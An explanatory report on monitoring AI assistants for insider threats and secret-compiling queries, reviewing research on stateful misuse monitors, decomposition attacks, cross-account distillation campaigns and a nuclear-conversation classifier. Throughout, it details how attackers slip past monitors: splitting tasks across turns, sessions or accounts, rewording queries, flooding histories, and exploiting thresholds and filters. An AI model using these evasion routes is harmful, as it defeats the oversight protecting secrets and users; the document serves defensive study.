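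The results are less impressive when researchers count false positives per day. Canale's behavior baselines found 89% of the CERT attacks but raised 291 false positives a day. Combining signals cut the false positives to between 1.5 and 5.4 a day, but also cut the detection rate to 46–47%. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports a similar reduction, from about 80 false positives a day to about 6, by requiring several kinds of evidence before an alert. It also tested a detector that used only text embeddings, which raised a false alarm about once every two days but found almost no insiders (F1 of 0.031). Embeddings may do better on real questions, since CERT mostly records actions such as logins and file copies, but this result is a reason to combine them with other features.

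Detection is easier in CERT because its employees' normal behavior is so regular. CERT's makers generated the data by random sampling from simple assumptions, so almost any departure stands out. In Yu and colleagues' own simulation, language-model agents play the staff of three 20-person organizations for a month, and the malicious ones do their ordinary work between attacks. The same four detectors averaged an F1 of 0.83 there. Because this is also a simulation, 0.83 isn't an estimate for a real office, but the drop from 0.99 shows how much the choice of data contributed to the higher score.

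*OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that CERT is static and lacks some realistic patterns, such as a thief gathering data in several phases. Researchers have therefore been testing new detectors on the same few fictional attackers for years. CERT also predates language models and contains no AI prompts.

Simulated data also lets researchers train on normal activity alone. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) trains its model on CERT activity with every anomaly removed. A real agency can't do that, because it would need to know which of its users were spies before building the detector.

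Canale also tried the detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, during which a team staged attacks. The baselines flagged people logging in to a machine for the first time, which happened 32,000 times a day. With a limit of 100 false positives a day, only one alert found any of the attackers' activity. The test was severe because the detectors had only one type of log and no information about anybody's job, but it also shows how often innocent people do something for the first time.

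### A detector in live use at Google

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of an insider-threat detector in live use. Google has run the detector, also called Facade, since 2018 to monitor access to documents, database tables and internal websites by a workforce of more than 100,000.

Facade scores each access by how improbable it is for the person making it. It describes the person mainly by their colleagues, such as those they meet with, share a manager with or exchange code reviews with. It describes a document only by who has opened it before. If the person's colleagues resemble the document's usual readers, the score is low.

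To train the model without examples of attacks, the engineers pair real people with documents that other people opened, and the model learns to tell these false pairs from real ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this ranks events by their lift:

lift = Pr(action | context) / Pr(action)

The context is the information Facade has about the person. Suppose the tug roster accounts for 2% of all file accesses at a base, but 10% of those by port schedulers and 0.2% of those by supply clerks. Dividing each group's share by the overall share gives a lift of 5 for schedulers and 0.1 for clerks, so a clerk's access is more suspicious. Opening a rarely read document isn't suspicious if its few readers all work on the subject.

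Facade doesn't read the documents. This could be useful to an agency that keeps text inside compartments and centralizes only an index of people and files, because that index would be almost enough to run such a system.

For the main test, 15 Google employees spent two weeks using their ordinary access to look for sensitive information about subjects such as unreleased hardware and AI research. Facade had to pick out their activity from everyone else's real activity. The highest-scoring attack event ranked in the top three per million. Finding activity against three of the four targets required auditing one event in 10,000, which is thousands of audits a day at Google's volume.

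The researchers therefore ranked people by their past week's activity. Analysts who audited the top ten each day would find three or four of the 15 volunteers and miss the rest. That is still impressive in a company of this size, and far more believable than an F1 of 0.99.

The test may also have favored Facade, because the volunteers had instructions to look outside their normal area of work, which is the behavior Facade is designed to detect. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect misuse of files relevant to a person's job, and that it doesn't apply to AI agents, which have no meetings or managers. They report that Facade found several unsuspected malicious events within weeks of its launch, but give no count of those events or of the false alarms since.

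Past attacks in the training data weaken the detector, but only gradually. When the researchers copied the volunteers' activity into the training data as if it were normal, Facade could still detect some of that activity with four copies of each event, but did worse than chance with 256.

One of Facade's filters is a problem for detecting compilation. It drops any resource that more than 2,000 people open in a day, because such resources are rarely sensitive. On a large network, the filter might drop a tide table, which was the first piece used to reconstruct the sailing date.

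### Decoys that no honest task should touch

A honeytoken is a planted file, password or record that has no legitimate use. *PHANTOM* (2026) explains that any contact with one is a policy violation, so detection needs no baseline of normal behavior. A decoy could in principle expose even a patient insider whose daily behavior is normal. However, generic decoys are easy to recognize. An experienced attacker will notice that a fake password with default settings and a bland username doesn't fit the organization, even though its format may be right.

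Retrieval complicates the use of decoys, because the assistant chooses the files. If security staff plant a false pier booking in the library, the assistant may fetch it for an officer who asked an honest question about the pier. The officer would trigger an alert, and the answer might include a ship that doesn't exist. An agency would have to keep decoys out of answers and raise an alert only when a user asks for one specifically, perhaps by the name of an invented project. Few collectors would happen to ask for it, and someone compiling a secret from tide tables and tug rosters wouldn't need to.

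In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) use decoys against people who copy a commercial model by collecting its answers. They built sets of 1,500 facts that are true but useless to the copier, such as obsolete medical classifications. When a session looks suspicious, the system mentions one of these subjects in its answers. Copying programs often choose their next question from names in the last answer, so the mention leads them to a chain of further decoys. In one test, more than 90% of the attacker's later questions were about decoys. After 500 questions, the copy agreed with the original on 54% of answers to a medical exam, compared with 62% without the defense.

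The system decides which sessions are suspicious by adding up points. Every query starts at 0.20. It gains 0.15 if it is at least eight tokens long and 0.15 if it contains words such as "define" or "explain". Up to 0.35 more accumulates as the session goes on. Dai and Dong simulated 500 innocent sessions of 50 questions each:

| Threshold | Innocent sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% |
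| 0.6 | 0% |

These rates are per session, so a regular user would risk a false alarm many times a year. The zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the score can't exceed 0.57 in a session of 50 questions. Dai and Dong also report some figures that don't fit the formula. They give an average score of 0.86 for attackers, although the points add up to at most 0.85, and detection at the fifth query, when the formula allows a score of only about 0.51. The actual scoring rule was presumably different, so the false-alarm figures are hard to rely on.

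Even if the figures were sound, this defense would not protect a secret very well. It wastes the questions of a program that tries to extract as much knowledge as possible, but a collector who wants one sailing date can ignore the bait. Suspicion also resets with each session. When the attacker rewrote questions to look less suspicious and split 500 of them over 20 sessions, the defense reduced the copy's agreement by only about one percentage point.

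An agency could still borrow the idea of adding a lead to an answer and recording who follows it. If the assistant mentioned a fictitious escort plan when someone asked about tugs, the collector might ask to see it, but the clerk who likes ships might ask too.

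## Tracking one user's questions toward a protected subject

Anomaly detection would probably miss the clerk who likes ships, but a stateful monitor might catch him by checking each of his four questions against the earlier ones to see what they could reveal together. This works only if the log shows that all four questions came from him.

Such a monitor keeps a stored state *s*. After question *q* number *t* and its answer *a*, it updates the state:

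*s*ₜ = U(*s*ₜ₋₁, *q*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

If the new state looks suspicious enough, the monitor alerts an analyst or blocks the answer. The designs differ mainly in what they store.

Suppose a clerk asks four questions to work out a ship's sailing date. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier questions can't catch him without flagging many other people, because it would treat the questions the same way if four different people on the base had each asked one. If it lets all four pass, he gets the date, but flagging the question about tugs would also flag every harbor pilot who asks it because they need a tug. A more capable model would not help, because the text of a single question doesn't show what else its author has asked.

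### Rereading the whole history

The simplest design stores everything the user has typed and has a language model reread it all whenever a new question arrives. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor of this kind in 2025 to detect decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The amount of text the model must process grows quickly. If each entry is 500 tokens long, a history of 100 entries contains 50,000 tokens, but rereading the history after every entry means processing about 2.5 million in total.

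Later tests of this design gave very different results. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used 582 harmful and 583 benign tasks from Yueh-Han's dataset. The harmful tasks were typically split into seven requests. A language model played the assistant and invented the results of its tool calls. With each monitor allowed to flag at most 10% of the benign conversations, a simple version of Yueh-Han's prompt found 94% of the harmful ones.

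Most of those flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as timely if it fell between the assistant's first harmful step and the completion of the task. Even at the threshold that gave the most timely flags, Yueh-Han's simple prompt produced one in only 14% of harmful conversations. The best monitor, which extracted suspicious quotations and then scored them, reached just under 50% but needed two model calls for each of the assistant's messages. An early flag matters less in an investigation than in a system that blocks answers, but an analyst who opened the clerk's log after his first question would find only a question about tides.

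Monitors would probably detect compilation less often than these rates suggest. A monitor given only the assistant's latest message still found 78% of the harmful conversations, so many of them must have contained a step that looked bad by itself, while the ship questions contain none.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, used a harder comparison. They generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, and gave the benign ones much of the same technical vocabulary. They held back 15% of the starting tasks for testing. Their own monitor, TurnGate, also reads the assistant's proposed answer before the user sees it. The clerk's question about tugs reveals something about the date only if the assistant answers it, and a monitor that reads only questions can't distinguish an answer from a suggestion to ask the port office.

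TurnGate tries to block the first answer that would complete the user's information. In the notation of Shen and colleagues, that is turn

*t*\* = min{*t* : Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1}

where *x*ₜ is the history with the new question and proposed answer, *g* is the harmful goal, and Suff equals 1 once the information is enough to achieve it. They trained a small model on examples labeled with this turn. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for blocking at the right turn and penalized it for blocking too early, too late or in a benign conversation.

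| Monitor | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked too early | Harmful: blocked at the right turn | Benign: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a general safety filter | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | 83.1% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 35.2% |
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 16.6% |

The sequential monitor looks far worse on this benchmark than on the other, probably in large part because of the benign conversations. Schedulers on a naval base ask about the same tugs that a spy would, so this benchmark seems the better guide to how a monitor would perform there. TurnGate is a clear improvement, but it blocks one in six benign conversations, which would make an assistant very annoying to use.

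TurnGate is also less reliable on subjects it wasn't trained on. When trained only on chemistry and tested on cybersecurity, it missed 50.3% of the harmful conversations and blocked 13.7% of the benign ones. When trained on cybersecurity and tested on chemistry, it missed 41.2% and blocked 26.1%. An agency would therefore want training examples for each protected subject, and people who know the secret would have to help write them. Repeated attempts also helped simulated attackers who could adapt to blocked answers, raising their success rate from 26% with one round to just under 68% with five.

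Rereading becomes less reliable when the history runs over many separate conversations. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave a model the full log of a user's prompts and asked it to find attacks spread over several sessions. The detection rate fell by about half on a harder set of scenarios, in which the attack was visible only across sessions. The logs were well within the model's input limit, so a larger limit would not have helped. A monitor that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments remained effective on both sets. The test used 54 scenarios per set and one family of models, which is enough to show the problem but not to measure it precisely. Azarafrooz also warns that when a monitor reads everything together, harmless fragments can combine into an instruction to the monitor itself.

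### Storing a summary or a short list

A monitor can avoid rereading by keeping a running summary of fixed size. DeepContext, which Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe, turns each question into an embedding and uses it to update a few thousand stored numbers:

*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ *h̃*ₜ

Here *h* is the summary and *h̃* is a proposed replacement based on the new question. The network computes *z*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old summary to overwrite. It checks every question, and each check takes less than 20 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor, however long the conversation has been.

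Albrethsen and colleagues tested the method on 210 conversations in which users gradually tried to get past a model's safeguards and 800 harmless ones. It reached an F1 score of 0.84. On this test set, that score could mean it caught 72% of the attacks with no false alarms, all of them while flagging 10% of the harmless conversations, or something in between.

A summary of this kind can also lose early information. If each new question overwrites 10% of it, about half a percent of the first question's contribution remains after 50 more. The network can learn to preserve important details, but it has to identify them when they first appear, and a question about tides doesn't look important. An analyst also can't read the stored numbers to find out why the monitor raised an alert.

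A short list of the user's most suspicious questions is easier to inspect. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) had a safety filter score each question separately and stored only the 30 highest-scoring ones for each user. For each new question, a model used the list to classify the user as harmful or not, which adds one model call per question.

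Brown and colleagues simulated users who had already asked between 10 and 400 questions. The harmful users' questions included fragments of biology and cybersecurity problems that commercial models refuse to answer, while the benign users' questions were fragments of problems that the models do answer. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, using the list raised the chance of ranking a random harmful case above a random benign one from 71% to 86%. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 76% to 79%. These figures don't measure how many innocent users an agency would flag. Brown and colleagues also found that harmful users could raise the false-alarm rate of every classifier they tried by mixing in many harmless questions.

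In the ship case, the filter that decides what to store is the weak point. Suppose the clerk has asked 400 questions and the filter scores his four about the port as no more suspicious than the rest. The chance that all four are among the 30 on the list is about one in 38,000.

### Grouping separate conversations

Another way to save work is to sort conversations by subject and examine a group only when it starts to look suspicious. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this for attacks spread over many accounts, and the same monitor could sort one user's conversations.

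A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then embeds the request with its context and adds it to the group with the nearest center, or starts a new group if none is close enough. For each group, it stores the center and a deduplicated list of suspicious exchanges. A language model reads that list together with the new request only if the request itself has a fairly high score or the group has accumulated several moderately suspicious exchanges. About 99% of requests therefore had almost no added delay.

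This works best when the pieces of an attack resemble one another. During two months of testing, people trying to defeat the monitor found that they could spread one attack over several nearby groups by changing vocabulary or renaming files. The researchers responded by comparing each request with a set of related groups. That might not be enough to catch the questions about the ship, because tides, food deliveries, tugs and pier bookings are different subjects. Even if the four questions landed in one group, their suspicion scores would all be close to zero, so the language model would never read them.

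### A ledger of what the user has learned

To keep a ledger, someone first lists the pieces of information that together reveal a secret. The monitor then records which of those pieces each user has received, even if the questions looked innocent.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, built a ledger for harmful projects. Experts divided each project into components. For each conversation, a language model read the assistant's answers and marked each component as present (1) or absent (0). The ledger then combined the marks from all of a user's conversations:

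*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ

The symbol ∨ means "or", so a component stays marked once any conversation has supplied it. For the sailing date, the components could be the tide window, the last food delivery, the tugs' absence and the next pier booking. The clerk's ledger would read 1000 after his first question, then 1100, 1110 and 1111. Irrelevant questions in between would not change the ledger, and the first answer would count as much after a month as on the first day. A monitor with a threshold of three components would alert on the 19th, about a month before the ship sails.

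Isak and Dressman compared three monitors, all using the same model, on 336 test scenarios:

| Monitor | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation judged alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| List of the 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Ledger | 75.0% | about 95% |

The ledger's precision follows from its reported F1 of 84.0%. If half of the scenarios were attacks, the ledger flagged about 4% of the harmless ones and caught about five more attacks than the list. That is a small lead, and the attacks involved only two kinds of project. The ledger held up better, though, when an attacker flooded the history with copies of earlier messages. With 25 copies, the list's detection rate fell from 59% to 43%, while the ledger's fell from 73% to 66%.

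Counting components treats them all as equally revealing. For a date, the ledger could instead store the days that remain possible. In the clerk's case, that list shrinks from 10 days to 4, then 2, then 1. This method tracks one small fact exactly, but it also needs a way to handle answers that reveal something only in combination, such as those about the fuel delivery and the patrol.

Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, worked out such a method for AI tutors. A tutor is supposed to help with homework without giving away the solution, but a student can ask for one step per session. For each student, their ledger stores the problem as a graph of steps, with the results the tutor has disclosed (*D*) and the methods it has demonstrated (*M*). The steps the student can now work out form the smallest set *C* for which

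*C* = *D* ∪ {*v* : *t*(*v*) ∈ *M* and parents(*v*) ⊆ *C*}

A student can work out step *v* after seeing the method the step uses, *t*(*v*), and obtaining every earlier result the step depends on. In the patrol example, the earlier results are the delivery date and the three-day delay, and the method is addition. The system withholds an answer if it would let the student derive the final result or would raise the share of derivable steps above a limit, normally half.

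In a simulation of 3,000 problems, 33.8% of step-by-step attacks succeeded against a gate that kept no record between sessions, and 24.6% succeeded against the ledger. With the ledger, the weaker of two kinds of honest student still finished 94% of problems. Lowering the limit to a quarter cut successful attacks to 13.6%, but honest completion fell to 85.9%. The remaining attacks succeeded mostly because the simulated students already knew how to do some of the steps.

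In tests with two small language models and 60 four-step problems, the ledger did no better than the forgetful gate against compilation. Both let through 6% of step-by-step attacks with one model and 7% with the other. The ledger was more effective when students asked for a worked solution to the same problem with different numbers, reducing leaks from 58% to 8% with one tutor and from 100% to 18% with the other. Muttineni and colleagues suggest that longer problems and more sessions would help the ledger with split requests too, as they did in the simulation.

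Withholding an answer is riskier when protecting a secret than when preventing help with homework, because the clerk can infer from the refusal that he is close to the secret. The monitor could silently alert an analyst instead, but then the clerk would get the answer.

### Recognizing a secret the builders may not see

A ledger for the sailing date has to list the facts that reveal the date, so anyone who reads the ledger learns how to find it. The company that builds the monitor and the administrators of an unclassified network may not be authorized to know this. If the ledger also tracks which days are still possible, it contains the sailing date after the clerk's fourth question.

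The best-documented attempt to get around this concerns nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, spent a year testing what Anthropic's Claude models would reveal. It then gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share this information with Anthropic's staff.

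Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and benign. Because Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations and the NNSA couldn't share everything it knew about weapons, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones. It ran these through the classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

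In preliminary testing the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described the 5.2% as benign conversations labeled harmful, but Axios corrected the story. Some other reports also called them false positives.

The absence of false positives is only limited evidence of a low false positive rate. Anthropic also reported that 96.2% of all labels were correct, which implies that almost three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If there were 500 prompts, only about 135 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of benign prompts would still have about a 1 in 15 chance of labeling all 135 correctly.

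The classifier produced some false positives when Anthropic began running it on part of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that only discussed the events. A second stage, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless, although context from other conversations usually makes a stateful monitor more likely to flag a user. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fairer test than the artificial prompts, although the testers' prompts were deliberately worrying.

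Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, objected to the project in *Wired* in October 2025. She argued that if Claude had never learned sensitive nuclear information, its failure to reveal any in the NNSA's tests wouldn't show that the agency's questions were thorough. In her view, a classifier based on such inconclusive results and on common nuclear knowledge would fall well short of real nuclear safeguards. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work prepares for future risks, and that the classifier was an example.

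Khlaaf's point about the tests seems right, and outsiders can't check how good the indicators are. But the Nth Country Experiment suggests that a model trained only on the open literature could help someone design a bomb. It is reasonable to have a monitor in place before finding out how much such a model would help.

The method is harder to apply to a sailing date. Few people have a reason to ask how to design a nuclear weapon, so the subject alone is a useful warning sign, but many people on a base have a reason to ask about tides and tugs. An indicator vague enough to share, such as "questions about port movements", would flag the whole port office, while a precise one would reveal the four facts.

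A government agency, unlike most private companies, can also copy the query log from an unclassified network to a classified one over a one-way link. A monitor there can use the full list of protected facts, and only cleared analysts see its alerts. The monitor can't block an answer in time without sending a signal back, and that signal could itself reveal something. A delay of a few hours would hardly matter in the clerk's case, since the clerk takes more than three weeks to ask four questions.

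### Whether the Pentagon's classification pilot could supply the list

Even on a classified network, someone must specify what a monitor should protect. The pilot that Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered in October 2026 could help. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the pilot will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools developed by the Air Force. Feinberg's memo calls for a small deployment within six months, or by early April 2027. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions.

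A reference that software can search would improve on guides scattered among hundreds of officials. Some rules could go into a ledger almost unchanged. For example, a monitor could apply the rule in ISOO's training booklet about theater-wide outages by counting the reports each user has received.

Most decisions would need more work. An entry stating that a ship's sailing date is Secret doesn't mention tides, food, tugs or piers, so somebody who knows the port would have to add them. A language model could propose these connections, and a person with the right clearance could check them. The reference also wouldn't include combinations that no official has ruled on.

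A digital reference could also be wrong. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabeling but might also produce errors faster. A monitor that took its list from ACME would repeat any mistakes in it. Wallin also warned that faster declassification could let an adversary piece together sensitive information from released fragments, so the pilot might add to the problem that a ledger is meant to track.

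A complete list of what the department considers secret, with the harmless facts that lead to each item, would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The agency could give each monitor only the entries for the data its assistant can reach, so that a theft at one naval base would not expose the rest. The best time to write those entries is probably when an official first decides to classify the information, because the official already has to describe the damage that disclosure would cause.

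## Linking queries spread over many accounts

A ledger of what each user has learned fails when a reconstruction is spread over several accounts. Suppose four people each ask the base's assistant one of the ship questions and then share the answers. Their ledgers read 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. None reaches the threshold of three components, although together the four people know the sailing date. The log contains all four answers, but no field in it shows that the accounts are connected.

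The monitor has to infer which accounts are linked, because merging everyone's ledgers wouldn't help. On a busy base, somebody asks about tides, food deliveries, tugs or piers almost every day, so the merged ledger would soon reach 1111 and stay there.

For classified information, this problem arises mainly on public services, where one person can open many accounts. Someone abroad could use those accounts to reconstruct a secret. Only the provider has the complete log, but the provider usually doesn't know which facts are secret.

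On a closed government network, where accounts are registered under real names, linking them matters only if several cleared people cooperate or someone has stolen accounts. Theft is probably easier to detect, because a thief is likely to depart from the owner's usual hours, devices and subjects, whereas colleagues who cooperate can each keep to queries that fit their own job.

The main methods for linking queries across accounts come from commercial AI services, where the concern is harmful tasks and the copying of models. Results from those services are therefore only indirect evidence of how well these methods would work on classified systems.

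### Comparing each request with everyone's earlier ones

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the hardest version of the problem, in which requests arrive with no names, accounts or network addresses attached. The TwinGate system looks for harmful tasks that someone has split into innocent-looking requests. For example, a question about how overloaded circuits cause house fires could be part of a plan for insurance fraud.

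An ordinary embedding would keep a question about circuits apart from one about the insulation on old wiring. TwinGate uses an encoder (a program that produces embeddings) with special training to bring such fragments together. All the fragments of one harmful task get the same label, and so does the original request. For each harmful item *i* in a batch of training examples, the training tries to reduce

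*L*ᵢ = −(1/|*P*(*i*)|) Σ_{*p* ∈ *P*(*i*)} log [ e^(*z*ᵢ·*z*ₚ/τ) / Σ_{*j* ≠ *i*} e^(*z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ/τ) ]

Here *z* is an item's embedding, *P*(*i*) is the set of other items with the same label, and τ is a constant. The fraction grows as item *i* moves closer to its partner *p* relative to the rest of the batch. Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, so the training pushes harmful fragments away from them but never pulls harmless requests toward one another. A symmetric version of the training and a version without the original requests both did far worse. The original requests help because a full request is related to each of its fragments even when the fragments have little in common.

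This encoder can also group harmless requests by accident, so TwinGate runs a second, frozen encoder that still measures similarity in the ordinary way. When a request arrives, TwinGate first uses the frozen encoder to look for a near copy among all earlier requests. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier verdict, so a popular harmless question doesn't raise an alarm just because many people ask it. Otherwise, TwinGate uses the trained encoder to find the closest earlier request and blocks the new one if the two are similar enough. It then stores the new request's embeddings from both encoders, along with the verdict.

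A single match triggers a block, but the first fragment of a new task normally gets through because there is nothing to match it with. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. Requiring two matches instead of one lowered the detection rate from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 3.62 million requests, made up of about 604,000 separate harmless requests and fragments of about 251,000 harmless tasks and 8,681 harmful ones. They used the same three language models to split both kinds of task, so that a monitor could not identify the harmful fragments by their writing style. On the tenth of the data held back for testing, TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful tasks and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that reread a fixed window of recent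 requests blocked more than 10% of harmless requests.

TwinGate's detection rate is per task, while its false-alarm rate is per harmless request. A task counts as caught if TwinGate stops any one of its fragments, so blocking only the clerk's fourth question would count as a success, although the first three answers already give away most of the secret.

The harmless tasks also came from general collections of instructions, so few of them probably asked for the same information as the harmful ones. Harmless and harmful questions about a naval base would be much harder to separate. If an agency trained the encoder to group questions about tides, food, tugs and piers, it would also group those of honest schedulers, and TwinGate could block the second scheduler who asked. Better training can't remove this difficulty, because no system can tell from requests alone who pools the answers. Sun,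 Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved this in August in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*.

Hardware is less of an obstacle. TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, and one processor could store about 6 million past requests. At the rate people used GenAI.mil in its first five months, that would cover between ten days and six weeks. Merging similar entries let the system work almost as well with storage for only a quarter of the requests, so the same memory would cover between six weeks and six months.

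### Looking for accounts that change subject together

TwinGate ignores accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, instead keeps each account's queries together and looks for accounts that behave like a group. The aim is to catch someone copying a commercial model through many accounts, none of which sends more queries than a typical user.

Each week, the monitor first builds a topic fingerprint for every account. It embeds the account's queries and combines them into a list of numbers, one for each of many random probes ω:

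*f*ₐ(ω) = Σ_*q* e^(−*i* ω·φ(*q*))

The sum runs over account *a*'s queries, φ(*q*) is the embedding of query *q*, and *i* is the square root of −1. Queries about one topic contribute similar values, which add up to a large number, while values from scattered topics tend to cancel out.

The monitor then compares the fingerprint with traffic from the four previous weeks by subtracting what the same number of ordinary queries would have produced. This keeps an account from standing out just because its queries are about a popular topic. The monitor also subtracts any change common to all accounts that week. The remainder is the account's deviation, *d*ₐ.

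The next step is to search for accounts that moved in the same direction. For accounts *a* and *b*, the similarity is

*r*ₐᵦ = (*d*ₐ · *d*ᵦ) / (|*d*ₐ| |*d*ᵦ|)

This similarity is 1 if both accounts have shifted toward the same subjects and about 0 if their shifts are unrelated. Dividing by the sizes of the deviations keeps one innocent user with an obsession from dominating the search. The monitor then uses the table of similarities to pick the accounts whose shifts best fit a single shared direction.

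Finally, the monitor scores that group. The score rises if the group's queries concentrate on a broad topic and falls if they are near copies of one another, as queries from innocent groups often are. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, which Khilar set from past weeks so that about 1% of innocent weeks should exceed it.

The threshold has to be set using weeks of real traffic because innocent groups also send similar queries. Many students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. A copying campaign can be detected only if it stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week.

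Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, using scrambled network addresses in place of accounts. Khilar then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks of data that had not been used to develop it. The simulated campaign used 50 accounts to send about 1,640 math problems a week, or roughly 33 per account. For comparison, simulated test teams ran a standard set of math problems through the model from several accounts, as a legitimate customer might.

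The table gives the share of weekly samples in which each version of the monitor raised an alarm. The first version gives more weight to accounts with larger deviations, the second is the one described above, and the third scores up to 20 candidate groups and keeps the highest score.

| Version | Copying campaign | Test team, 10 accounts | Test team, 3 accounts | No added group (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
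| Size and direction | 86% | 87% | 88% | 1.8% |
| Direction only | 100% | 100% | 34% | 1.9% |
| Up to 20 groups | 97% | 97% | 93% | 1.9% |

The detection rates of 86% to 100% are impressive, particularly since monitors that judged each account alone caught at most 1% of the same kind of campaign. Khilar ran those simpler monitors only on the earlier weeks used for development, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The results are also more believable than most in this field because they come from a single run on weeks not used for development.

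But the monitor flagged legitimate test teams about as readily as copiers, with one exception in the table. It detects a coordinated change of subject. On a naval base, an order to prepare a ship for sea would produce such a change, as planners, supply clerks and port schedulers all began asking about the same ship. The monitor would correctly detect that they were acting together, but an analyst would be wrong to take that as a sign of spying.

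An alarm also identifies only part of the group. In the development tests, 94% to 100% of the accounts flagged by the first version belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. An investigator could start from the flagged accounts but would still have to find the rest.

The more serious limit is the campaign's share of the monitored accounts. In the main tests, that share was between 14% and 50%. Where it was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate. In larger simulated populations, the first version stopped picking the right accounts, although the campaign's accounts would still have exceeded the threshold if it had scored them together.

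On GenAI.mil, 2.5% of 1.7 million users is more than 42,000 people. An agency could run the monitor separately for each base, where 2.5% might be ten people. But the monitor covered only accounts with at least ten queries in a week, and the average GenAI.mil user sent roughly one to three prompts a week in the first five months. The monitor would also exclude four people who ask one question each.

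Khilar derives mathematical bounds on detection and recommends that providers first measure how coordinated their innocent users are. By one measure, real users were 1.14 times as coordinated as randomly shuffled ones during the development weeks and 2.22 times during the later weeks. Military users probably coordinate more than the public, since units work from shared orders and schedules. An agency could measure its users' coordination from existing logs before paying for a monitor.

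The same approach works better when investigators already have some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar could recover 96% to 100% of all its accounts by adding those with the most similar deviations. A real investigation would do worse, because the test assumed that investigators knew how many accounts the campaign had and could use the test data to set the threshold. The result still suggests that query monitoring is most useful for extending a list of accounts first found through other evidence.

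### Signals that linked accounts in real campaigns

Public reports of copying campaigns give examples of those other clues. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. For each case, it names the signals that linked accounts to one another or identified the company behind them.

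| Company | Exchanges | Signals named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns of traffic, shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request metadata |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, timing that matched the company's product plans |

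Request metadata is information other than the text that accompanies a request. Anthropic also compared network addresses across the campaigns, and in some cases other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own services.

The prompts also helped link the accounts. Anthropic describes a pattern in which hundreds of accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. One such prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and would have looked harmless by itself. The repetition showed what the accounts were doing, but shared payment methods are much stronger evidence that one organization controlled them.

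Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers newer campaigns but gives less detail about how the company connected the accounts. It describes in general terms the metadata and signs of irregular activity that Anthropic uses to find accounts in reseller networks.

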